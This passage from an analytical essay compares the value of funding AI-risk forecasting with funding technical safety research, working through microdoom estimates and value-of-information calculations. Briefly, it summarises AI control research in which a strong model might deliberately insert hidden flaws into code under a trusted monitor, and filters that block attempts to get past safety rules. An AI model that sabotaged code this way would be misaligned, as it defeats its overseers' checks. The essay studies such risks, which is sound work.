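# Comparing the value of forecasting and technical research for reducing AI risk

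## The choice and the unit of comparison

Many researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and funders, companies and research groups are working to make one less likely. Some of this work is forecasting, which produces probability estimates about AI progress, its risks or the effects of policies, or models and scenarios that yield such estimates. Some is technical research, which tries to make AI systems safer by solving problems such as how to detect deception or keep a system within its instructions. The two kinds of work draw on the same donors and, to some extent, the same people.

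Suppose a funder has $2 million and can hire either a forecasting team or a technical team. If a person-year costs $400,000, including salaries, computing and overheads, the money buys about five person-years. That cost is invented and on the high side. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, puts the yearly cost of a person in AI safety at $70,000 to $150,000, in an analysis done some years before it was published. At those rates, $2 million would buy between 13 and 29 person-years. But a lower cost would enlarge either team, so the choice depends mostly on what each team would achieve with the same money.

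### What each team would produce

A forecasting team might run a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the non-profit research group's three-year panel, which collects probabilities from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record of accurate forecasts). In 2026 the panel estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, under a demanding definition that requires a system to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert answered 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

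The team might instead build a model, such as the AI Futures Model, which *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revises. That model started from measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete and estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive. An automated coder is defined as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

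A technical team produces methods and tests of those methods. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to get useful code from a strong model that might deliberately insert hidden flaws. In one set-up, a weaker, trusted model checks the code, and human reviewers spend their limited time on the most suspicious pieces. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters blocked most attempts to get round the model's safety rules, though they required some extra computing.

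Some work sits between the two kinds, and what it produces determines where it belongs. Capability measurement, which tests what AI systems can already do, yields neither a probability nor a safer system, so on its own it belongs to neither kind. It becomes forecasting when a team extrapolates from a measurement to a date, and technical research when a team turns the measurement into a test that a safeguard has to pass. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is an example of the step into forecasting. People disagreed about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research implied, so METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would follow under several hypothetical conditions.

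Threat modelling describes step by step how harm could happen. It is forecasting when it produces a probability for each path to harm, and technical research when it produces an attack that engineers then learn to stop.

Scenario writing counts as forecasting work, although some of the people who value it most would object. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a narrative published in 2025 about how AI could overtake its human developers within a few years. In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, one forecaster set such work apart from surveys and prediction markets, because its main value lies in new frameworks and not in specific numbers. That is a fair point about where the value lies. But readers do take dates and probabilities from scenarios: in the same thread the forecaster and the essayist were soon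 exchanging odds on whether a "robot economy" would cover a fifth of the oceans by the end of 2032. (The forecaster gave it about 33%.)

### Counting in microdooms

A survey result and a software filter have no obvious common measure except their effect on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which both teams hope to lower. Four terms make it possible to score them on that effect. The figures in the list are invented.

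- A microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an AI catastrophe: work that lowers it from 10% to 9.9999% averts one microdoom.
- Expected value is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability: a project with a 1% chance of averting 1,000 microdooms, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 10.
- Marginal value is what the next unit of effort adds, as opposed to the average value of all effort so far: if 100 researchers have averted 5,000 microdooms, the average is 50, but the 101st may add only 10.
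- Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it: if a safeguard averts 40 microdooms, and a rival group's version would have averted 30 of them anyway, the impact is 10.

The funder should care about the expected, marginal, counterfactual figure, which can be far smaller than the total that a successful field can claim.

The unit comes from a forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, and measures absolute reductions in risk. Going from 20% to 10% and going from 70% to 60% both avert 100,000 microdooms, though the first halves the risk and the second cuts it by a seventh. One additional career in AI safety averts 10 microdooms in one of the post's models and 49 in another. The post describes its models as extremely naive, and five person-years are only a fraction of a career. Funders also use the basis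 point, 0.01% of probability, which equals 100 microdooms.

Because the unit is absolute, at most 200,000 microdooms can be averted if the starting risk is 20%, and 10,000 if it is 1%. People disagree widely about the starting risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports a figure of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any number a wild guess and thinks the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may have different events in mind, since some people mean only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Here "catastrophe" covers all three, and a comparison between two teams has to use the same definition for both.

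The comparison also has to hold the period fixed. A commenter on the microdooms post points out that two people can agree on how much a piece of work lowers the risk over the next few years and still differ a hundredfold in the microdooms they credit to it. Someone who expects the danger to last for centuries will think that a few safer years leave most of the risk in place. People don't have to agree on whether the future could hold 10^20 people or 10^40, because that changes how much a microdoom is worth but not which team averts more of them.

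These estimates are still uncertain. NunoSempere warns that anyone who estimates risk reduction directly is quantifying personal belief rather than practicing science, and may produce numbers they don't trust themselves. The argument for estimating anyway is that the funder will choose one team or the other, and an explicit estimate at least shows which assumption the choice depends on.

### From the work to the risk

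A forecast leaves the AI systems themselves exactly as they were. It can lower the risk only if somebody reads it, decides differently because of it, and the new decision is better than the old one. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a company would delay a model's release if it thought the chance of a serious failure was above 50%. A forecast that moves the company's estimate from 10% to 30% may be a large improvement in knowledge, and for this decision it is worth nothing. (The expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before is the value of information.)

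A weather forecast helps little if the person receiving it cannot act on it. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, give the example of hail, which can destroy a crop. Warnings of severe thunderstorms generally come less than an hour ahead, when a farmer can do very little, so the farmer's losses depend heavily on the weather and hardly at all on the forecast. Crop insurance does help, but the decision to buy it depends on how often hail falls in the region, and a better warning adds little. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) says that people who issue forecasts to smallholder farmers should be able to name at least one high-value decision that their forecast could change at the time it arrives.

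At least one large funder of AI forecasting accepts the same test in principle. When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made forecasting a separate grantmaking area, *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024) gave the main goal as improving high-stakes decisions. The programme would fund projects that bring forecasts to relevant decision-makers, and projects that produce accurate forecasts on questions that could plausibly influence their decisions.

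Technical research reduces risk only if someone finds the result, a developer adopts it, and it works on the systems that matter. If a team has a 10% chance of finding a technique, developers have a 50% chance of adopting it, and the technique would avert 400 microdooms once adopted, the expected value is 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 microdooms. These inputs are also invented, and the result does not subtract what others would have found. Technical research therefore depends on other people's decisions too, but once a company has built a filter into its product, the filter works on every request without anyone having to be persuaded again, whereas a forecast has to influence each new decision.

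Either chain can also end in harm. A forecast that wrongly reassures a company may lead it to drop a useful precaution. NunoSempere raises the possibility that the AI safety community as a whole has done damage by alerting less scrupulous people to how powerful AI might become. A microdoom score can therefore be negative, and estimates should allow for that.

### Why accuracy scores, citations and paper counts fall short

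Accuracy is the most visible measure of a forecast, but it can't replace tracing these chains, because it doesn't apply to a software filter and doesn't determine how useful a forecast is. Researchers often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's quality, meaning its match with events, from its value, meaning the benefit that decision-makers gain by using it. Doswell and Brooks give the extreme case of a service that always predicts the opposite of the weather. Its forecasts are as inaccurate as possible, yet a sensible user could still benefit from them by preparing for the reverse. In their more realistic case, a forecaster issues more warnings in order to catch a larger share of dangerous events. The forecasts improve on that measure, but a user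 who loses a lot from false alarms is worse off.

The value of a real gain in accuracy depends on the user's stakes. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026) models a user who picks an action *a* before learning the true state θ and loses γ(*a* − θ)², where γ represents the user's stakes. A forecast that reduces the expected squared error by *z* is worth γ*z* to that user. The same improvement is worth four times as much to a user with a γ of 0.8 as to one with a γ of 0.2, and nothing to a user with no stakes.

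Both kinds of work do at least produce papers and citations. Citations show that other writers noticed the work. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute lists mentions in the International AI Safety Report, *The Economist* and the *New York Times* as public but diffuse evidence of influence. A reader can cite a forecast without changing what they do, and a company can adopt a safety technique that hardly anyone cites.

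Paper counts have a similar weakness, which NunoSempere describes in a discussion of intermediate outputs. Quality-adjusted paper counts may be reasonable for comparing two similar research groups, if impact rises roughly in line with the number of papers. But comparing papers with other outputs, such as policy engagement or mentoring, requires an exchange rate, and setting one amounts to estimating how much each output reduces risk.

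### Whose decisions count

The funder with $2 million is only one of the people whose choices affect the result. Funders can spread money over many projects, and a forecast may shift a budget much larger than its own cost. For example, a commenter on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* argued that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that has since closed, might have turned almost entirely to AI if it had come to see catastrophe as very likely. Individual researchers have one career each, so they cannot diversify much. An estimate of how soon dangerous systems will arrive affects whether they should spend years in training or start work now.

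AI companies control their systems, so they can apply technical results directly. They also decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive claims to have informed companies' policies on this. Governments rarely build AI systems, but they can impose requirements on the companies that do. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting advice, says it is advising a British minister's team on a central piece of policy. Both organisations have a stake in whether forecasting is judged useful, and outsiders can't check most of the details because they are confidential.

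People who have thought about the funder's choice tend to take one of three positions. Some would put technical research first, because a safeguard that works reduces the risk directly, while there is little evidence that forecasting has improved decisions. Others would fund forecasting, because a forecast that changes what a company, government or large funder does can redirect far more effort than went into making it. A third group would fund only some forecasting, mainly work that informs a specific decision or provides deep analysis, and would stop funding general platforms and tournaments.

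## Calculating the value of a better forecast

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes someone who must choose one action from a list without knowing the true state of the world, and who could run an experiment before choosing. It shows how to calculate in advance how much the experiment should improve the decision. A funder choosing between grants can use the same method to value a forecast.

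The method works with units other than money, as long as an extra unit matters as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, a clinic director deciding whether to replace an old drug with a new one can use the number of patients cured to measure both the consequences of the decision and the losses from further trials. Microdooms meet the requirement well enough when the numbers are small, since each one is the same absolute reduction in risk.

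### Two agendas and a threshold

Suppose a funder must give $10 million to one of two technical research agendas. Agenda S, for short timelines, protects the kinds of system that companies already build. Agenda L, for long timelines, is basic research that takes years to produce results but would then protect systems very different from today's. The table gives the microdooms that each agenda would avert, and all four numbers are invented.

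| | Advanced AI comes early | Advanced AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda S | 10 | 3 |
| Agenda L | 2 | 8 |

If *p* is the funder's probability that advanced AI comes early, the expected value of S is 10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and the expected value of L is 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*). The two are equal when 13*p* = 5, which makes *p* about 38.5%. This probability is the decision threshold. The funder should choose S if *p* is above it and L if *p* is below it.

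A funder can also calculate the threshold from the loss each mistake would cause, which is often easier to estimate than the full value of each agenda. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the difference in value between the action someone took and the best action in hindsight an "opportunity loss". A funder who picks S loses 5 microdooms if AI comes late (8 − 3), and one who picks L loses 8 if it comes early (10 − 2). The threshold is 5/(5 + 8), again 38.5%. Someone who thinks every number in the table is ten times too high will get the same threshold and make the same choice, but will value any forecast a tenth as much.

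### What perfect information would add

If a funder thinks early and late are equally likely, S is worth 6.5 microdooms and L is worth 5, so without further information the funder would fund S.

Now suppose the funder could learn for certain which it will be. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, imagined a clairvoyant and asked how much a decision-maker should pay for the answer. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint his 1966 paper on the subject, *Information Value Theory*, in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If the clairvoyant says "early", the funder keeps S and averts 10 microdooms. If the clairvoyant says "late", the funder moves to L and averts 8. Before hearing the answer, the funder can expect to avert 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 microdooms. Perfect information therefore raises the expected number averted by 9 − 6.5 = 2.5.

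In Raiffa and Schlaifer's general form, with *u*(*a*, θ) as the value of action *a* when the true state is θ, the value of perfect information is

E[max *u*(*a*, θ)] − max E[*u*(*a*, θ)],

where "max" picks the best action and E is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the decision-maker learns the state and then chooses, and in the second the choice comes first. The whole gain comes from the cases in which the answer changes the choice. An answer of "early" is worth exactly zero to a funder who was going to choose S anyway, however surprising or important it might be in other ways. An answer of "late" is worth 5, and it has a 50% chance of coming, which is another way to reach 2.5.

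No real forecast of the arrival date can be worth more to this decision than perfect information about it, which would be worth 2.5 microdooms. This ceiling is easy to calculate because it doesn't require an estimate of how good any forecast is. Raiffa and Schlaifer therefore recommend starting with it. If a study costs more than perfect information would be worth, it needs no further analysis.

### What an imperfect forecast adds

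A real forecast is sometimes wrong. Suppose one has a 70% chance of being right whether AI comes early or late. The funder has to work out how likely early AI is after each possible forecast, choose the best agenda for each, and then average the results over the forecasts.

If 100 funders were in this position, AI would come early for 50 of them and late for the other 50. The forecast would be right for 35 funders in each group and wrong for 15. So 50 funders would hear "late", and AI would still come early for 15 of them, or 30%. That is below the 38.5% threshold, so they should switch to L, which is worth 6.2 at that probability, while S is worth 5.1. The 50 who hear "early" should raise their probability of early AI to 70% and stay with S, which is then worth 7.9. The average is 0.5 × 7.9 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 7.05, so the forecast adds 0.55 to the 6.5 that the funder could expect without it.

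If a forecast is right 80% of the time, a "late" forecast lowers the probability of "early" to 20%. L is then worth 6.8 and S 4.4, so the gain is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, a "late" forecast lowers the probability to 40%, which is still above the threshold. S is then worth 5.8 and L 5.6, so the funder chooses S whatever the forecast is, and the forecast adds no value even though it is informative.

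For this funder, a forecast has to be right more than about 61.5% of the time to be worth anything. Above that, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.065 microdooms, up to the full 2.5 at 100%. Improving accuracy from 75% to 80% would therefore add about a third of a microdoom, while improving it from 55% to 60% would add nothing, even though it would count as progress on any accuracy score.

These calculations assume that the funder knows how accurate the forecast is. If the funder believes it is right 80% of the time but it is right only 60% of the time, they will switch to L after every "late" forecast and lose an average of 0.1 microdooms compared with ignoring it. If they followed a coin toss instead, they would lose 0.75 microdooms. A forecast can therefore have negative value when its users trust it too much, which is one reason the measured accuracy of AI forecasts matters when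 comparing forecasting with technical research.

### The starting probability

The same forecast can be worth a lot to one funder and nothing to another with the same budget and agendas. Suppose the second funder already gives a 90% probability to "early". S is worth 9.3 to them. Perfect information would raise this to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, a gain of only 0.5, because it has only a 10% chance of changing their choice.

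The forecast that is right 70% of the time adds nothing. Out of 100 such funders, AI comes early for 90, and 27 of them wrongly get a "late" forecast. AI comes late for the other 10, and 7 of them correctly get a "late" forecast. So after a "late" forecast, the probability of "early" is still 27/34, or 79%, about twice the threshold. A forecast would have to be right more than 93.5% of the time to change this funder's decision.

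The table gives the gain in microdooms from each forecast, including for a funder who starts exactly at the threshold.

| Forecast | Starting at 38.5% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 70% of the time | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Perfect | 3.08 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The funder at 38.5% is indifferent between the two agendas and gains the most from every forecast in the table. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) finds a similar pattern for choices between a sure result and an uncertain one whose value follows a bell curve. It reviews earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between the two options. It then shows that an imperfect source also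 captures the largest share of the value of perfect information at that point. In the table, a forecast that is right 70% of the time captures 40% of the value of perfect information for the funder at 38.5%, 22% for the funder at even odds, and none for the funder at 90%.

In Bickel's example, an oil company could drill a well whose net value it estimates at $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Before drilling, it can pay $2 million for a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. If the company cares only about average profit, perfect information would be worth $3.96 million, and Bickel's formula puts the survey's value at about $0.83 million, or 21% of that. The survey is worth so little because the company already leans well towards drilling, and a middling survey would seldom change its decision. Allowing for the company's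 dislike of risk raises the survey's value to about $1.26 million, which is still less than it costs. Bickel therefore rejects two quick arguments for buying the survey. One is that perfect information is worth almost twice what the survey costs. The other is that a correlation of 0.5 makes the survey half as good as perfect information, and so worth about $2 million.

Under the same formula, value can rise faster than quality. If the correlation were 0.625 instead of 0.5, a 25% improvement, the survey would be worth about 80% more to a company that cares only about average profit. Advocates of funding better forecasts can cite this increase, but critics can reply that improving a forecast adds no value if it is still too weak to change a decision. Which argument applies to a particular forecast depends on how far the decision-maker is from the threshold for choosing differently.

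It also depends on what other forecasts are available. Bickel notes an earlier finding that the values of separate pieces of information don't generally add up. In the running example, one forecast that is right 60% of the time adds nothing for the funder at even odds. But two such forecasts whose errors are independent add 0.26 microdooms together, because when both are "late" the probability of "early" falls to about 31% and the funder switches. With forecasts that are right 80% of the time the effect goes the other way. One adds 1.2 and two add 1.44, so the second is worth only 0.24. (Forecasters who read the same papers and extrapolate the same measurements won't have independent errors, which makes a second forecast less useful in both cases.)

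### From the calculated gain to the real one

The gain of 1.2 microdooms assumes that the funder follows the forecast's recommendation and that nobody else would have provided the same information. Dropping these assumptions means multiplying the gain by two probabilities. The first is uptake, the probability that the decision-maker acts on a forecast that recommends a change. Uptake applies to the whole gain here because, for the funder at even odds, only "late" forecasts recommend a change, and all the gain comes from them. The second is the probability that equivalent information would not have arrived anyway, from another forecasting group or the news. With invented values of 40% for uptake and 50% for the second probability, the forecast adds 1.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24 microdooms.

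Multiplying the two probabilities assumes they are independent, but they may not be, since a funder who pays close attention to forecasts is also more likely to come across someone else's. Decision theory can't provide either probability, and the probability of uptake in particular has to be estimated from evidence about how funders, companies and governments behave when a forecast contradicts their plans.

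Without a forecast, $10 million spent on S buys 6.5 microdooms, or 0.65 per $1 million. If extra money would buy microdooms at the same rate, a forecast that adds 0.24 microdooms does as much good as giving S about $370,000 more, so the funder shouldn't pay more than that for it. With full uptake and no other source, the limit would be about $1.85 million. These figures assume a steered budget (the money whose use a forecast could redirect) of $10 million. A forecast that steered ten such budgets, each with the same table of results, would be worth ten times as much.

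A forecast has positive value only if the decision-maker can still choose between the options. If the funder has already signed a contract for S, or no competent team is available to carry out L, the forecast can't improve the decision. The forecast must also have some plausible result that would move the decision-maker across the threshold. The 70% forecast doesn't meet this condition for the funder who starts at 90%.

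The forecast also has to arrive in time. If the funder has already spent $4 million of the $10 million, only $6 million remains to redirect, and a gain of 1.2 shrinks to 0.72 if returns are proportional to spending. The gain shrinks further if moving staff between agendas is costly. Finally, the decision-maker has to act on the forecast. If any one of the four conditions is entirely unmet, the forecast's value is zero.

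Forecasters can check most of this before starting work by asking the funder what the options are, what probability would change the choice, and when the decision is due.

### Budgets that can be split

The S and L example treats the choice as all or nothing, but most funders can divide their money. Dividing it helps when returns diminish, meaning the first million spent on an agenda achieves more than the tenth. If each agenda instead averts a fixed number of microdooms per dollar, giving half the money to each averts an average of 5.75 microdooms at even odds, less than the 6.5 from S alone.

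A simple way to represent diminishing returns is to let value rise with the logarithm of spending, so that each doubling of an agenda's budget adds the same amount. Suppose too that money for S helps only if AI comes early and money for L only if it comes late, and that the stakes are equal, meaning that a doubling is worth as much in one case as in the other. If the funder gives a share *x* of the budget to S, the part of the expected value that depends on the split is

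*p* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*).

Moving a little more money to S gains *p*/*x* and loses (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). The two are equal at the best split, where *x* = *p*. So a funder who gives a 60% probability to "early" should put 60% of the money into S. Under these assumptions, any change in the probability, however small, should change the split.

A funder who uses a probability *q* when the right one is *p* will choose a share of *q* instead of *p*. Subtracting the value of that split from the value of the best one gives the loss:

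*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. For small errors it is close to (*p* − *q*)²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)), so the loss grows with roughly the square of the error. If the funder uses 50% when the right figure is 60%, the loss is 0.020. If the funder uses 57% when the right figure is 53%, it is 0.0032. The first error is two and a half times as large as the second, but the loss is about six times as large.

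Because of the logarithm, a loss of 0.020 has the same effect as cutting the whole budget by about 2%, or $200,000 out of $10 million. A loss of 0.0032 is equivalent to about $32,000, which would barely cover a few months of one forecaster's salary. So a forecast that corrects a large error could pay for itself even on a modest budget, but one that changes 57% to 53% would need a much larger budget to do so.

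Errors near 0% or 100% cause larger losses than errors of the same size near 50%. If "early" has a true probability of 5% and the funder uses 1%, the error is again four points, but the loss is 0.041, twice that of the ten-point error above. The early scenario gets a fifth of the money it should. At *q* = 0 the loss is infinite, although that partly reflects the logarithm, which makes zero funding infinitely bad.

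The rule that the share equals the probability holds only when the stakes are equal. If doubling the relevant budget is worth three times as much when AI comes early, a funder who thinks early and late AI are equally likely should put 75% into S. Better information about the stakes can then matter as much as better information about the date. Real budgets probably fall between the two models, since a funder can vary the size of grants but a research team below a certain size can't function. Such a funder will often leave grants unchanged after a small change in probability, but move a whole team's funding after a somewhat larger one.

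### Barrett's method for catastrophic risks

The funder in these examples is comparing research agendas, so it doesn't need to put a dollar value on preventing a catastrophe, although most value-of-information calculations require one. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) aims to avoid that requirement for global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are events that could badly damage or destroy human civilisation. Published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity, and Barrett thinks the usual method of valuing lives in dollars may be inappropriate at this scale.

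His alternative asks how much research could cost before it stopped improving the risk reduction that each dollar buys. Say that the best measure before the research costs *c*ᵇ and lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by *r*ᵇ, while the best measure after it costs *c*ᵃ and lowers the probability by *r*ᵃ. If the research itself costs *w*, the funder breaks even when *r*ᵇ/*c*ᵇ = *r*ᵃ/(*c*ᵃ + *w*). Solving for *w* gives

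*w* = *c*ᵇ × (*r*ᵃ/*r*ᵇ) − *c*ᵃ.

For the funder at even odds, each agenda costs $10 million. Perfect information raises the expected reduction from 6.5 to 9 microdooms, so *w* is 10 × 9/6.5 − 10, or about $3.85 million. Dividing the gain of 2.5 microdooms by S's rate of 0.65 microdooms per $1 million gives the same answer.

When the costs and risk reductions are uncertain, Barrett's final equation takes the average of the whole expression. The derivation in his appendix mistakenly replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, on the grounds that the operations are linear and that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated. But division is not linear. For example, the average of 1/2 and 1/4 is 3/8, while one divided by the average of 2 and 4 is 1/3. The assumption that costs and probabilities are uncorrelated also fails once research can change which measure is chosen, because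 switching measures changes both the cost and the risk reduction.

In the S and L example, the mistake more than doubles the estimated value of the research. Suppose the funder applies the final equation to each case separately and then averages the results. If AI comes early, S is the best agenda both before and after the research, so the research is worth nothing. If AI comes late, the equation gives 10 × 8/3 − 10, or $16.7 million. The average is $8.3 million, more than twice the correct figure. Barrett also infers from the equation that research can have positive value even when the best option is sure to stay the same. Such research is worth nothing in Raiffa and Schlaifer's theory, and the treatment of ratios seems to cause this error too.

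Barrett illustrates the method with asteroids, comets and nuclear war. Easily visible asteroids and comets at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 300,000 years, and astronomers have yet to find about 15% of them. Dark comets are much harder to see, so he assumes their impact rate is between zero and four times that of all the visible objects. Both rates could also be off by about a factor of two in either direction. For catastrophic nuclear war, he uses a yearly probability between zero and 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 as the most likely value.

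The money could go to either of two measures. Tracking visible objects and deflecting them would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and prevent between 10% and 90% of the catastrophes that those objects would cause, but it would not prevent catastrophes from dark comets or war. A year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, at $0.70 per person per day, and would prevent between 10% and 90% of the catastrophes from visible objects, dark comets and war.

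Stockpiling food lowers the risk about 2.5 times as much per dollar as tracking does when nuclear war is included, but tracking is about 20 times as cost-effective as stockpiling when it is excluded. The measure that looks worse on average has a 20% chance of being the better one in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second. Barrett estimates that perfect information is worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it.

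The $400 million figure conflicts with his own break-even condition. His model drew 10,000 sets of inputs, so stockpiling can have come out ahead in only about ten of them, and those ten seem to account for the entire value, at roughly $400 billion each. Yet even on the most favourable inputs the model allows, stockpiling lowers the yearly risk by only about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar, a third of the average for tracking. Knowing when to switch could therefore raise average cost-effectiveness by at most 0.035%, which would justify less than $3 million of research for a $7.5 billion programme. If nuclear war is included, the error could be in either direction, and finding its size would require running the model again.

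Barrett offers both results as upper limits. A corrected calculation would still give only an upper limit, because it would assume research that removes all uncertainty about the hazards and the measures, which no real programme could do, and would leave out the chance that nobody acts on the findings. Barrett calls the model notional. It omits some newer asteroid surveys, considers only two measures, and leaves out benefits such as the use of stockpiled food in a pandemic. It also assumes a coordinated decision-maker with no budget limit who always buys the most cost-effective measure. He acknowledges that in reality many agencies, charities and companies share the responsibility, each with a limited budget and other aims.

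## Calculating the value of technical research

The expected value of technical research can be written as a product, minus any harm the work does:

value = *P* × *A* × *S* × Δ*F* − *H*.

*P* is the probability of a catastrophe from one type of failure, such as an AI system deceiving its developers, if nobody solves that problem. *A* is the chance that developers adopt a solution once it exists, and *S* is the share of the risk that an adopted solution removes. Δ*F* is how much the research increases the chance that someone finds the solution before companies run systems that could cause the catastrophe. *H* is the expected increase in risk from the research itself.

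The running example uses invented values of 5% for *P*, 40% for *A* and one half for *S*. A solution that was certain to arrive in time would avert 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1%, or 10,000 microdooms, compared with no solution. A team of five would avert only a small part of that, because it slightly raises the chance of finding a solution.

### Risk, adoption and the share removed

The risk figure has to cover only the failure that the research addresses, since a method for detecting deception would not stop a government from misusing an obedient system. A funder can start from a published estimate of total AI risk and divide it among the failures. The value of technical research therefore depends on a forecast, even if the funder doesn't pay for one, and the choice of forecast matters a great deal. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used a risk of 0.75% and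 attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group later pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. That correction alone would multiply a microdoom score by 33.

Adoption depends on what the solution costs to run, how much it slows a product down, and whether customers or laws require it. A funder can look at how quickly companies adopted earlier techniques with similar costs, or ask the engineers who would install this one. A simple average across developers can mislead because some cause more of the risk than others. Suppose half of developers are careful, cause a quarter of the risk and have a 70% chance of adopting the solution, while the other half cause three quarters of the risk and have a 10% chance. Average adoption is 40%, but weighted by risk it is 25%, which would cut the estimated value of the team's work by more than a third.

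The share of risk removed is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can stage the catastrophe to see whether the solution prevents it. Researchers can test a safeguard by attacking it on today's models, but later systems may fail in other ways. Economists who study catastrophes often assume a figure. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) follows an earlier paper on asteroids in assuming that mitigation halves the risk, because this seems more sensible than assuming it eliminates the risk. It then tries other values. The running example also assumes that the risk is halved, with no better basis for the figure.

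### Problems of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how many person-years it would take to detect deception reliably. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate the cost fairly well. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt considers one-off problems whose difficulty is unknown, such as proving a conjecture. He assumes that each takes a fixed total amount of work, *D*, to solve, and that any less achieves nothing.

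Someone who can't tell whether *D* is closer to 1,000 or 100,000 should spread their belief over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range contains more than 30% of the probability. The simplest spread that can pass the test is flat on a logarithmic scale, so that *D* is as likely to fall between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance that *z* person-years will be enough is

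*F*(*z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Let *x* be 100 person-years and *y* be 1,000,000. That makes four tenfold ranges with a 25% chance each. Suppose 5,000 person-years of work on the problem will happen before the deadline whatever the funder does. The chance that this is enough is ln(50)/ln(10,000), or about 42%. Five more person-years raise it by

ln(5,005/5,000) / ln(10,000) ≈ 0.00011,

which is about 0.011 percentage points. Multiplying by 10,000 microdooms gives about 1.1 microdooms for the funder's $2 million. With $10 million the funder could pay for 25 person-years and avert about 5.4. That is not far from the 6.5 assumed for agenda S earlier, but since both figures rest on invented inputs, the agreement means nothing.

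The first 5,000 person-years of research have an expected value of about 4,250 microdooms, an average of 0.85 per person-year. The next person-year is worth 0.22 microdooms, so a funder who used the field's average to value the team's work would overestimate it about fourfold.

Two refinements raise the result a little. First, the 5,000 person-years include past work, so if 2,000 of them have already passed without success, the funder knows that *D* is above 2,000. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the range that this work has ruled out and rescales the rest, which raises the value of the five person-years from 1.1 microdooms to 1.6. Second, *P* is the risk if no solution arrives, while published risk estimates usually allow for the safety work that people expect. If 5% were such an estimate, the corresponding *P* would be about 5.5%.

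Technical research is a field of many problems, but Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that the same curve should hold for a field as for a single problem. Suppose that about as many problems take 1,000 to 10,000 person-years as take 100 to 1,000, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve. If researchers start with the easy ones, each group takes ten times as much work as the last and yields roughly the same benefit. He points to American drug approvals, which have risen roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, though he notes that this may have other causes specific to the drug industry.

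Assuming logarithmic returns may be too pessimistic for a field as young as AI safety. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. If the first 5,000 person-years produced the same 42% chance but returns followed a square root, five more person-years would be worth about 2.1 microdooms. This is weak evidence, because the number of good researchers is a doubtful measure of progress.

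### When the logarithm is wrong

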